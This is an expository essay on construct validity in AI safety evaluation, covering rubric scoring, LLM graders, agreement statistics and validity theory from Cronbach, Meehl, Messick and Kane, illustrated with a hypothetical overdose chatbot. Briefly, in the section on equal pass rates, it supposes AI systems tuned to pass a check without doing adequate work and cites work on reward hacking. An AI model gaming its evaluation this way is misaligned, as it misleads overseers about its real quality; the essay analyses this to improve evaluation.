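# Rule Compliance and Real Adequacy: Construct Validity in AI Safety Evaluation

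## Automated rule checks and the judgements they stand in for

A rule check is an automated test of whether an AI system's output meets a requirement set in advance, which may be as simple as a word limit or as detailed as a page of expert guidance. Evaluators rely on rule checks because AI systems produce far more work than people can read. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write thousands of replies in an hour. A developer comparing two versions of a model wants a score for every reply, as does a government office testing a model for dangerous abilities.

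Every rule check, such as a word counter or a test suite, stands in for the slower judgement of a person who could read the reply or the code and decide whether it is adequate. How far a pass on the check supports a favourable judgement is a question of construct validity. Psychologists use this term for how well evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of something nobody can observe directly, such as competence or safety. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from government evaluators in nine countries and the European Union, describes automated evaluations as "increasingly central" to how organisations measure AI. But *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the American standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible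 evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

### Strings, test suites and rubrics

The simplest rule checks search an output for specific text. Inspect, the evaluation software of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes several, documented in AISI's *Standard Scorers*. One of them passes any output that contains a target string. If the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the target is "Paris", both "Paris" and "Certainly not Paris" pass.

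In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) compiled 541 prompts with 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword or a ban on commas. Even these checks can fail a reply that follows the instruction. If a model is told to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and puts that sentence in bold, it has surely complied, but the email fails an exact comparison because of the asterisks that make the bold type. The researchers therefore added a looser score, which checks eight versions of each reply, for example with the asterisks, the first line or the last line removed, and passes the reply if any version passes. GPT-4 followed every instruction in 79.3% of prompts on this score, up from 76.9% on the original score. The looser score can also wrongly pass a reply that exceeds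 a word limit, because removing a line may bring it within the limit.

Code of this kind also checks only the finished text. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) cites "read each file individually" as an instruction that no such program can verify, because a model that ignored it may produce the same text as one that followed it.

Software developers have long had their own rule check, the test suite, which is a collection of small programs that run the code and compare what it does with what it should do. In SWE-bench, the best-known AI benchmark built on test suites, a model writes repairs for real bugs reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, describes how the benchmark was built. The builders looked for repairs that human developers had already made and accepted, kept those that came with new tests, and ran the tests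 to confirm that they failed before the repair and passed after it. According to *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), a model's repair counts as a success when the tests that expose the bug now pass and the older tests still pass.

Tests cover the cases their authors thought of. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a SWE-bench task about a curve-fitting function, PolyFit, that had to handle missing data. The test used only data with gaps in both the x and y values, and an AI system's incorrect fix passed it.

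Evaluators use rubrics for outputs such as essays, legal advice and laboratory plans, which cannot be checked by matching a string or running code. A rubric is a list of weighted requirements, called rubric items, against which somebody scores an output. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement and requires rubric items to be explicit, organised, separable from each other and independently verifiable. It contrasts rubrics with holistic judgement, which gives the whole output a single rating. The items it calls atomic are scored yes or no, according to whether something is present rather than how much of it there is.

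*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is a large example. It has 1,100 questions in law and finance, written by 182 professionals, and each question has a rubric of 10 to 30 items. One question is about how a bank can keep enough liquid assets through a market shock. Its rubric gives 10 points for stating the liquidity ratio formula correctly, 10 for at least three numerical early-warning signs, and 7 for at least two ways of timing payments. Items can also carry negative weights for content a good answer should leave out, such as a discussion of an irrelevant section of the US tax code.

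A second language model, called an LLM grader, usually marks the answers. It receives the question, the answer and a rubric item, and returns "met" or "not met". *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) evaluated the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results, using a separate grader request for each of 41,180 rubric items across 3,474 summaries.

### From marks to a score

The usual rubric score adds up the weights of the items that the output meets and divides by the total of the positive weights:

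$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of item $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the grader marks the item met and 0 if not. For example, a rubric might have positive items worth 10, 7 and 3 points and one penalty of −5. An answer that meets the 10-point and 7-point items, misses the 3-point item and incurs the penalty scores (10 + 7 − 5) / 20 = 0.6.

Penalties can push an answer's score below zero, and benchmarks handle this differently. Akyürek and colleagues average a model's scores first and replace only a negative average with zero. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on summaries of clinical evidence, sets each negative score to zero before averaging. A model that scores 0.8 on one answer and −0.6 on another averages 0.1 by the first method and 0.4 by the second. The second method therefore counts a disastrous answer the same as an empty one.

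The weights are judgements too. In *EvidenceAgentBench*, an answer loses 6 points for one fabricated citation, more than the 5 it can earn for getting both the direction and the size of a treatment's effect right. Scores also depend on whether a criterion is worded as a penalty or a reward. Suppose a rubric has one item worth 10 points and a penalty of −5 for containing an error. An answer that meets the item but contains the error scores 5/10, or 0.5. If the rubric instead awards 5 points for avoiding the error, the same answer scores 10/15, or 0.67. Akyürek and colleagues propose a second formula that removes this difference by rescaling each score between the lowest and highest that the rubric allows.

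A weighted sum also lets strengths offset weaknesses. The *PRBench* instructions reserve weights of 8 to 10 for items without which an answer "would fail to adequately address the prompt", yet an answer that misses only one 10-point item on a 100-point rubric still scores 0.9. An AISI team built a rubric that prevents this. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink had models write instructions for genetically engineering a petunia, and scored them on a ladder from 0 to 10 on which each rung requires everything on the rungs below. A plan that misses something on the third rung scores 2, however good the rest is. Because two very different plans can fail at the same rung, the team also reports a weighted list of partial credits.

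### Why evaluators use them

The first reason to automate grading is to save time and money. *PaperBench*, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce machine-learning papers, found that grading one attempt can take an expert tens of hours. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen of AISI judged it too expensive and slow to have experts grade every answer, so experts there grade a sample and an LLM grades the rest. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found that in several cases their best LLM grader came at least as close to expert grades as a small pilot group of human graders did, for less than a thousandth of the time and money. Those human graders were not experts, so the finding is about replacing cheap human labour and leaves open whether an LLM can replace a specialist.

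A program that counts words gives the same count for the same text, whoever runs it. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) identifies scalability and reproducibility as the attraction of program checks. LLM graders are less consistent, but everyone who uses the same model and rubric at least starts from the same place. A rule check also leaves a record of which items an answer missed, and outsiders can inspect the items themselves, whereas an expert's verdict of "not good enough" may be hard to argue with or learn from. Akyürek and colleagues had a second set of experts review the items, and these experts accepted 93.9% of them as sound.

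*Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* (Black, Arbeid and colleagues) requires any evaluation submitted to AISI's suite for autonomous systems to be scored automatically, without manual grading, and recommends a simple pass or fail as the main result. It also discourages asking a model to rate outputs with a number, because such ratings have known problems with accuracy and bias.

Automated rule checks push evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine can score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns of this and advises evaluators to compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

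### Compliance and adequacy

Late at night, someone tells a chatbot that they have taken too many tablets. The company that runs the chatbot scores replies to such messages with a three-item rubric: +6 for naming an emergency number, +4 for a kind tone, and −5 for offering a diagnosis. The chatbot answers warmly, gives the number, offers no diagnosis, and advises the person to get some sleep and ring in the morning if they still feel unwell.

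The score is 10/10. A clinician would call the reply dangerous, because it tells a person who needs help now to wait.

This reply is compliant, meaning that it meets all the stated requirements, and all three of the LLM grader's marks are correct. But the reply is not adequate. Adequate work is good enough for the purpose it serves, and that includes meeting requirements nobody wrote down.

Adding an item, say −8 for advising delay, lowers the score to 0.2, but someone has to foresee the fault first. A serious medical rubric would probably catch this reply, because physicians who write rubrics do think of such faults. HealthBench, the set of health conversations and rubrics on which *Does the Citation Matter?* draws, has a shared item on emergency referral, and 12,218 of the 41,180 items in that study describe content to avoid. However, the longer rubric would still give full marks to a reply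 that urges the person to get help at once and then suggests driving to the hospital alone.

A rule check can also fail the better reply. "Get an ambulance now and take the packet with you" scores zero because it contains no number and no particular warmth. Pencharz and colleagues saw the same weakness in their laboratory rubrics, which give low scores to plans that take valid routes the rubrics do not list.

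A gap in the rubric is a different fault from a grader misapplying it, and needs a different remedy. The petunia rubric required a plan to name the exact DNA carrier, or vector, that it would use, but the LLM grader often accepted a generic one. When experts used the same rubric to regrade a small sample of plans that the grader had called feasible, they marked down more than 70% of them. Comparing the grader's marks with an expert's, item by item, exposes that kind of error. It would not expose the gap in the tablet rubric, because the expert and the grader would agree on all three items.

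### Counting the errors

To find out how often compliance and adequacy differ, an evaluator needs to test the rule check against an independent measure, called a reference standard. This is usually expert judgement, which is imperfect because experts disagree with each other. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator runs a rule check on 1,000 outputs, and experts then judge whether each one is adequate.

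| | Adequate | Inadequate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the check | 500 | 200 (false passes) | 700 |
| Fails the check | 100 (false fails) | 200 | 300 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

A false pass is an output that passes the check and is inadequate by the reference standard. A false fail is the reverse.

Agreement is the share of outputs that the check and the experts classify the same way, which here is (500 + 200) / 1,000, or 70%. This is only 10 percentage points higher than the agreement from a check that passes every output, which would match the experts on the 600 adequate outputs, or 60%.

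A different figure, the share of passing outputs that are adequate, shows how far a pass can be trusted. That share is 500/700, or about 71%. Before the check, a randomly chosen output had a 60% chance of being adequate, so a pass raises that chance only modestly. Half of the 400 inadequate outputs also passed. For the operator of a medical chatbot, this last figure is probably the one that matters, and it can't be worked out from either the 70% or the 71% alone.

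Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for luck. The check passes 70% of outputs and the experts approve 60%. If the two had nothing to do with each other, they would both say yes to 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of outputs and both say no to 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%, and so agree on 54% by chance alone. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was available beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.54}{1 - 0.54} = \frac{0.16}{0.46} \approx 0.35$$

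A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than luck. The check that passes everything gets exactly 0.

Real graders show the same gap between percent agreement and kappa. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026), an LLM graded students' short answers to science questions. It matched the human label 76% of the time with two possible grades (kappa 0.51) and 57% of the time with five (kappa 0.34).

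Akyürek and colleagues report a kappa of about 0.60 between their better LLM graders and experts, close to the 0.59 between one expert and another. Both figures measure agreement on individual rubric items. They are evidence that the graders apply the rubric much as an expert would, but not that an answer with a high score is adequate.

### Equal pass rates, unequal work

Suppose a second system, System B, produces 1,000 outputs on the same tasks as System A, the system in the table above. The numbers for System B are also invented.

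| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes and is adequate | 500 | 300 |
| False passes | 200 | 400 |
| False fails | 100 | 50 |
| Fails and is inadequate | 200 | 250 |
| Pass rate | 70% | 70% |
| Adequate by the reference standard | 60% | 35% |

The two systems tie on a leaderboard, but in use A does adequate work almost twice as often. B's developers may have tuned it on the check, a risk that grows when they use rubric scores as training rewards, or B may simply tend to include the phrases the check looks for. Either way, the 71% found by validating the check on A's outputs would not hold for B, where only 300 of the 700 passes (43%) are adequate. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen have a related worry about their LLM grader. When a new AI system is much more capable than earlier ones, or comes from an unfamiliar family, they typically have experts grade 50 fresh answers from it in each evaluation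 and compare the experts' marks with the grader's.

Total scores can hide differences between models even when every mark is correct. Akyürek and colleagues found that models with similar totals differed widely on particular skills.

### Correlation and reliability

Studies of rule checks often report correlation where a reader might expect agreement. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 (one rises as the other falls) through 0 (no such pattern) to +1 (they move together perfectly). It does not measure whether the scores are the same. If experts give five replies 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points out of ten, and an LLM grader gives them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is +1 even though every grader score is two points higher. With a pass mark of 5, the experts pass one reply and the grader passes three.

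A high correlation with expert grades is useful for ranking outputs but much less useful for judging whether a given output is good enough. Pencharz and colleagues report that their automated scores correlated strongly with expert grades after several rounds of revision. The petunia plans that experts marked down by a dozen per cent come from the same programme of work.

Reliability is the consistency of a measure across raters, items, or occasions. (Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen instead use the word for how often the LLM grader agrees with an expert.) A word counter is perfectly reliable, but its output doesn't measure the quality of medical advice. LLM graders vary from run to run, so Pencharz and colleagues run theirs ten times on each plan and take the median. This reduces the effect of random variation but doesn't correct any leniency that all ten runs share.

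To measure how much consistency improves accuracy, Deng and colleagues also ran their grader ten times on each answer and kept a grade only when enough of the runs agreed. When they raised the required agreement from 55% to 95% of runs, accuracy on the two-grade task rose from 77.4% to 81.1%, and the grader left about one answer in seven to a human. Even at the 95% threshold, nearly one in five of the grades it kept disagreed with the human label.

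## Construct validity and the steps from a passed check to adequate work

Even when an expert and an LLM grader agree on every item of a rubric, the work may not be good. Psychologists had the same problem with personality tests in the 1950s, because nobody can observe anxiety or hostility directly and so they had no answer key to check scores against. From 1950 to 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association determined what publishers should investigate before releasing a test. Two of its members, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, then explained the committee's main innovation, construct validity, in a paper that theorists still debate.

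### Constructs and the predictions that give them meaning

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, begin with the older ways of validating a test. An investigator can correlate its scores with an outcome people care about, such as success in a job, or show that its questions fairly sample some body of material. Construct validation is for cases in which nobody accepts any single outcome or body of material as an adequate definition of the quality being tested. Cronbach and Meehl call such a quality a construct, a "postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". A doctor's competence is one example. The definition needs only a slight extension to cover the adequacy of a chatbot's reply to someone in danger.

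Their worked example is a test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation can be used to predict sweating without interpretation, but the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more support, because X might instead measure academic ambition. Other correlations help to decide between the two. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking, and 0.68 with an established anxiety questionnaire. It has almost no correlation with social class, career aims or values, although a measure of ambition should correlate with them.

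None of these correlations alone would prove the claim. The support comes from how well the whole pattern fits a set of statements about anxiety, such as that anxious people look tense to those who live with them. Cronbach and Meehl call such a set a nomological network, or network of laws, and hold that a construct gets its meaning from its place in one. Some of the laws may connect constructs only to each other, but others must connect constructs to things people can observe, or no result could count against the claim.

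A network for emergency replies might include the claims that adequate replies get more people to treatment in time, that deleting the instruction to seek help makes a reply worse, and that adding a paragraph of pleasantries doesn't change its adequacy. Each claim yields a prediction about rubric scores. If the pleasantries raise the score, the third prediction has failed, which points to a problem in the rubric or the network.

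Finding out what is wrong is harder. Cronbach and Meehl list three possibilities: the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory about the construct is false, or the study was poor. A test's developer will be tempted to keep the test and blame the theory. Cronbach and Meehl warn that "this way lies delusion" unless the developer goes on to do research with a better theory. For anyone who only wants to use the test, the burden of proof is on the test.

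The network also has to be public. Suppose one psychologist counts only open assault as aggressiveness and a colleague also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the colleague that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first psychologist that it doesn't. The label "safe" on an AI benchmark can cause the same confusion.

Even the criterion used to check a test is part of the nomological network. Cronbach and Meehl imagine checking a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist has rated one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. The test consists of counting the dots in a drawing, which on the face of it is as good a sample of rigid behaviour as straightening a blotter. There is no reason yet to treat the psychiatrist's ratings as the standard for judging the test.

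A candidate measure can even replace the standard it was first checked against. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot. Thermometers later proved more consistent than touch, and physicists worked out why mercury expands with heat, so people stopped treating touch as the standard. A rule check could in principle replace clinicians' judgment in the same way, but it would first need evidence of its own, such as a record of predicting what happened to patients better than clinicians could. Agreement with clinicians can't provide that evidence.

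Cronbach and Meehl doubted that a single number could usually express construct validity, but they showed how to put bounds on it. When two measures are linearly related, the square of their correlation is the share of the variation in one that goes with variation in the other. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a supposed creativity test correlates 0.40 with an arithmetic test. Then at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity test's scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the scores also correlate 0.60 with success on a practical puzzle that takes some creativity, perhaps at least 0.60² = 36% of the variation is relevant. Creativity's share then lies between 36% and 84%, and more studies can narrow the range. The 36% bound is less certain because the test and the puzzle may share something other than creativity.

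The same calculation applies to a rubric whose scores correlate 0.5 with reply length. If length is unrelated to adequacy, at least 25% of the variation in scores is irrelevant. That is a big assumption, because a good reply sometimes needs more words.

The same test can support one conclusion but not another. Cronbach and Meehl write, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

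### Messick on the meaning of scores

Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) restates the theory from his 1989 chapter. Shepard's *Evaluating Test Validity* describes that chapter as the culmination of a burst of theoretical work in the 1980s. Messick defines validity as a judgement of how far evidence and theory support the way people interpret scores and the actions they base on them. Validity is therefore a property of what the scores mean, which depends on who takes the test and where, as well as on the test itself. So a pass on the same check could mean a 71% chance of adequate work from one hypothetical system and a 43% chance from another.

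He uses "score" broadly, to cover portfolios, clinical appraisals and ratings of artistic products, so his theory extends fairly easily to machine output.

Messick names two threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that the assessment leaves out something important, as when the tablets rubric had no item about delay. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something outside the construct raises or lowers scores. Difficult prose in a science test lowers the marks of poor readers who know the science. Pupils who have already seen a passage in a reading test get higher marks, and a model can score higher on benchmark questions that were in its training data.

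Messick says both threats are present in every assessment. The tablets rubric left out urgency and gave four of its ten points for tone. Whether tone is irrelevant is debatable. Messick calls deciding what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious". For example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but American mathematics teachers had made it part of a broader construct they called mathematical power. A clinician might likewise defend giving points for a kind tone, because a frightened person may ignore a cold instruction.

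He sorts the evidence for validity into six aspects. The right-hand column applies them to the tablets rubric.

| Aspect | What the evidence should show | An example for the tablets rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The tasks are relevant and cover the important parts of the construct | Emergency doctors find no serious omission in the items |
| Substantive | The processes that the theory describes really produce the responses | The chatbot gives the number because the message describes an overdose, and not whenever the word "tablets" appears |
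| Structural | The way of combining marks fits the construct | A warm tone can't make up for advice to wait |
| Generalisability | Scores hold across tasks, occasions, raters and groups | Misspelt messages and a second grader give similar scores |
| External | Scores correlate with what they should and not with what they shouldn't | Scores follow clinicians' holistic judgements and don't follow length |
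| Consequential | Using the scores does no harm that comes from a fault in the test | People don't come to harm because the rubric missed something |

The external aspect includes evidence from the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations between several attributes that researchers have each measured in several ways.

The structural aspect is easy to overlook. Messick discusses Michael Kane's analysis of a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. Kane, another measurement theorist, examined seven assumptions behind the test. None was about the total score, which lets strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others. Messick suggests that minimum requirements for each skill might place students better. Most AI rubrics also add up points this way, but the ladder AISI's team built for its petunia plans is one exception.

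Messick doesn't require all six kinds of evidence every time. If a study is too small or its outcome measure too unreliable, evaluators can rely more on other evidence, provided they make a convincing case for leaving the gap. In *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, Messick (1990) calls validity "a matter of degree, not all or none", and later findings can strengthen or undermine it.

### Borsboom's causal account

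Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that validity theory has become far too complicated. On their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury. A test can't measure an attribute that doesn't exist, and if the attribute exists but doesn't affect the scores, they measure something else or nothing.

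This makes validity a fact about the test that either holds or doesn't, whereas Messick treats it as a judgement about an interpretation, which can change as evidence comes in. Borsboom and colleagues would say that he confuses what validity is with how people find out about it. They describe current theory as being about "epistemology, meaning, and correlation", while they want to discuss what exists and what causes what.

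A word counter illustrates the difference. If longer replies tend to be better, word count will correlate with quality. But if someone makes the advice in a reply worse while keeping its length, the count won't change. On the causal account, the counter therefore measures length, however strong that correlation is. Messick's external evidence would lead to the same conclusion only if someone had collected replies in which length and quality did not rise and fall together.

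The two camps differ less in practice than in their definitions. Borsboom and colleagues want researchers to study the processes by which an attribute affects the scores, and to stop looking at its relations with other attributes. Messick thought that directly studying the processes behind people's responses might provide the most illuminating evidence of all. Shepard (2016), in *Validity Reprise and Progress*, objects that simplicity does not guarantee good science, and reads Borsboom and colleagues' main argument as a call for a strong theory of how people arrive at their responses, which Messick could have accepted.

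The causal account is hard to apply to AI outputs because it requires the attribute being measured to exist. The adequacy of a reply depends on who is reading it. The same sentence can be fine for someone who has taken one tablet too many and deadly for someone who has taken thirty. Adequacy may be a convenient summary of many features rather than a single attribute that causes the scores. Messick's theory avoids this problem because it covers any interpretation of a score, including those that involve no theoretical construct. But it also allows a word like "trustworthiness" to go on a leaderboard before anyone has settled what it refers to.

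An evaluator can use the causal idea without resolving the metaphysics by changing what makes a reply adequate and checking whether the score changes. If the tablets reply said "ring now" instead of "ring in the morning", a clinician's verdict should change completely, but the score on the three-item rubric would stay at 10/10. The rubric therefore doesn't measure this part of adequacy, however well its scores correlate with clinicians' ratings elsewhere.

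### Whether consequences belong to validity

A second dispute is about the effects of using a test. In *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment*, Messick (1979) separated the scientific question of whether a test measures what people take it to measure from the ethical question of whether they should use it for some purpose. By 1995 he had included both questions in validity, arguing that "validity judgments are value judgments" and always had been.

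He held that harm counts against a test's validity only if it comes from a fault in the test, a limit that critics sometimes miss. Suppose a company withdraws its chatbot's Welsh service because the chatbot scored badly in Welsh. If the replies really are bad, Welsh speakers have lost the service because of an accurate measurement, and whether the company should have withdrawn it is a question of policy. If the grader reads Welsh poorly and marked down good replies, the same loss is evidence against the test's validity.

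Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, thinks it was a mistake to merge support for what a score means with support for how people use it. He argues that these concerns are incompatible and that calling both "validity" has held back theory and practice. Borsboom and colleagues leave consequences out of validity altogether, since a test can cause any amount of harm while the attribute it measures still causes the scores.

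In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) includes both the interpretation and the use of a score in validation but judges them separately. Bad consequences can make a use unacceptable without showing that the interpretation was wrong, and evidence for the interpretation doesn't validate the use. This seems the most practical approach for AI evaluation, because one benchmark score may end up in a developer's release decision, a regulator's file and an advertisement. Each of those uses needs its own defence, and that matters much more than whether the defence counts as part of "validity".

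### From "passed" to "adequate" in four premises

In Kane's method, the evaluator first writes out every inference and assumption needed to get from the responses to the conclusion, then asks whether the argument is coherent, complete and plausible. More ambitious claims need more support, although they also tend to be more useful. For example, the claim that a chatbot is safe for people in a crisis needs far more support than the claim that its reply contains a telephone number.

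*Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for people who test trainees in simulations, tabulates Kane's inferences with the evidence for each. The following version is for a company that wants to release its chatbot because its replies about overdoses have passed a rubric:

1. Scoring: the grader marked the items correctly.
2. Generalisation: the items and test messages represent the whole domain, so another sample of them would give much the same score.
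3. Extrapolation: the score tracks adequacy in real use.
4. Decision: a score above the pass mark justifies releasing the chatbot.

The scoring premise is false if the grader makes mistakes. For example, it might accept "call the emergency services" as naming a number, or give the points for a number that works only in another country. A grader that marks each item correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets all three items of the tablets rubric right for 0.95³ ≈ 86% of replies, but would get every item of a 30-item rubric right for only 0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the total, so random errors distort it less than the consistent leniency experts found in the petunia grader. The primer suggests looking at how designers worded the items and how they chose and trained the raters.

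Generalisation fails if the company wrote its test messages in the clear English of adults who state exactly what they took. Real messages sent at two in the morning may be misspelt, or come from a teenager who only hints at an overdose. The three items are also only a sample of the possible requirements. If the company had asked a different group of clinicians, one of them would probably have mentioned delay, and the same reply would have scored far lower. This is construct underrepresentation again, because the 10/10 depended partly on which three items the company happened to write down.

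Sampling limits even a perfect record. Suppose the chatbot answers 200 test messages and clinicians find every reply adequate. If its true failure rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean run would be

$$(1-p)^{200},$$

which drops to 5% when $p$ is about 1.5%. The clean run therefore rules out, with the usual 95% confidence, only failure rates above 1.5%. A service that handles 100,000 such messages a year could still send 1,500 inadequate replies. And the sum assumes that the test messages are a random draw from the real ones, which they hardly ever are.

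Medical schools have met this problem in the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which students go through a series of short simulated encounters called stations. *Evaluating the validity evidence of an OSCE* (Yazbeck Karam, Park and colleagues, 2018) applied Messick's framework to an OSCE taken by 53 first-year students in Lebanon. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently students performed across the five stations, was 0.43; the usual target is 0.7. How well a student examined a neck was evidently a poor guide to how well the same student took a history. The researchers attribute the low value to the small number of stations. An evaluation that tests a chatbot on five kinds of emergency may have the same weakness.

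Extrapolation can fail even if the grader makes no mistakes and the company has tested every kind of message against every item its clinicians can think of. The test ends after one reply, but a real person may write back that they don't want an ambulance, and the next reply then matters a lot. A reply can also meet every item yet put its one urgent instruction after six paragraphs of sympathy. Evidence for the extrapolation premise has to come from outside the rubric. Messick suggests comparing novices with experts, so the company could have poison-centre nurses and members of the public write replies. If both groups received the same scores, the rubric would be failing to measure the nurses' expertise.

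Another way to judge a test's validity is to look at what coaching improves. Cronbach and Meehl cite a distinction between coaching that improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the score, which leaves the test's validity intact, and coaching that improves only the score, which shows that the test is a poor measure. A company that has revised its chatbot until it passed should want to know whether the revisions improved the chatbot's work or only its score.

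The last step is the pass mark, which can lead to a bad decision even when the marks are right, the sample is fair and the scores are a good guide to adequacy. Suppose the company adds the item about delay, so that the dangerous reply scores 0.2, and decides to release the chatbot if it averages at least 0.9 over 100 replies. If 99 replies are perfect and one tells somebody to wait until morning, the average is 0.992. The chatbot passes because the perfect replies outweigh the dangerous one in the average.

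A sensible threshold depends on what the errors cost. Let $B$ be the good an adequate reply does, $H$ the harm an inadequate one does, and $q$ the share of passing replies that are adequate. Acting on a pass does more good than harm when

$$qB > (1-q)H, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{H}{B+H}.$$

The invented System A, with 500 adequate outputs among its 700 passes, meets this condition only if $H$ is less than 2.5 times $B$. That share of adequate passes may be enough for restaurant recommendations. But if one missed emergency outweighs 99 good replies, more than 99% of the passes must be adequate. The company should also ask what people would do without the chatbot, since the alternative might be a telephone line that nobody answers.

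Yazbeck Karam and colleagues show one way to tie a pass mark to expert judgement. Examiners scored each student on a checklist and also gave an overall rating on a five-point scale. The researchers fitted a straight line to the two sets of scores and set the pass mark at the checklist score the line predicted for a "borderline" rating. This gave pass marks of 72% for the foot examination and 53% for counselling about thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder. The school's usual pass mark was 60% for every test.

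The method depends on checklist scores and ratings being related. At the history-taking station, the ratings accounted for only 16% of the variation in checklist scores, and the researchers concede that a checklist can be a poor marker of ability. Ten of the 53 students fell below the new pass mark at that station, but all 53 passed the exam as a whole because better scores at other stations compensated. Ratings and checklist scores matched more closely at the other stations, but this is less reassuring because the same examiner gave both.

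All four premises have to be true. If the evidence makes each of them 90% likely, the chance that all four are true is about 66% if they are independent, and could be as low as 60% if they are not. If any premise is false, the company loses its reason for thinking the chatbot is good, though the chatbot may still be good.

### Two objections

One objection is that these steps are unnecessary because an organisation can simply define "safe" as following its rules. Everyone can read that definition, graders will seldom disagree about it, and developers know in advance what counts. Lawmakers weigh similar advantages when they choose between precise rules and open-ended standards. This kind of definition is also correct for some purposes. If a contract asks for 500 words, a text of 500 words meets it, and there is no hidden attribute to infer.

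But people still use "safe" in its old sense. Parents who read that a chatbot is "safe for teenagers" will infer something about harm to teenagers, not about a list they have never seen. Cronbach and Meehl use hunger to make this point. An experimenter can define hunger as the time since an animal last ate. But if she cares about what the animal's body needs, that definition is inadequate because it ignores how much energy the animal has used since.

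The definition would also make it impossible to correct a mistake in the rubric. Under the three-item rubric, telling someone to wait until morning is safe by definition. The company adds an item about delay because it thinks that verdict was wrong, and it can think so only if it has some idea of safety that doesn't come from the list. It would do better to say "follows our rules" when it means that, and to claim separately that replies that follow its rules seldom do harm. That claim restates the extrapolation premise and needs the same evidence.

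A more modest defence of rule checks is that passing may be necessary for adequacy, even though it isn't sufficient. Code that crashes on starting is useless whatever its other merits, and checking for a crash takes almost no effort. This is right, and ruling out inadequate outputs is probably the best use for many rule checks. If every adequate output meets the requirement, a fail proves that an output is inadequate, but a pass removes only one reason for rejecting it.

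How much a pass should raise anyone's confidence depends on how many bad outputs the check catches. Suppose that 60% of outputs are adequate, that all of these pass, and that the check catches a share $f$ of the inadequate ones. Then

$$P(\text{adequate} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.4(1-f)}.$$

If the check catches half of the inadequate outputs, a pass raises the chance of adequacy from 60% to 75%. If it catches a tenth of them, the chance rises to 62.5%. Once developers have trained almost every system to meet a requirement, the share of inadequate outputs that the check catches, $f$, falls towards zero, and a pass provides almost no information about adequacy, even though the requirement is still necessary. Meeting ten necessary requirements doesn't establish adequacy either, unless there are grounds for thinking the list is complete.

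The requirement also has to be necessary. The better reply said to get an ambulance but didn't name an emergency number, even though naming one might look like a safe requirement. Anyone who wants to use an item as a filter should read some of the outputs that fail it, because the counterexamples are among them.

### How AI evaluation took up the theory

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, adapted this body of theory to AI benchmarks. They distinguish a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly, from a construct, which nobody can. For example, accuracy on the questions in a linear algebra textbook is a criterion, and mathematical reasoning is a construct. The evaluator decides whether a claim is about a criterion or a construct, states the claim explicitly, and asks whether the evidence supports it directly or only through another construct.

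In their example, a system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. One could claim that the system can also answer the textbook questions, which is a short step because the contest problems often draw on similar techniques. Claiming that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert goes much further beyond the evidence. The 15 correct answers don't establish this larger claim, though it may well be true and other results may establish it.

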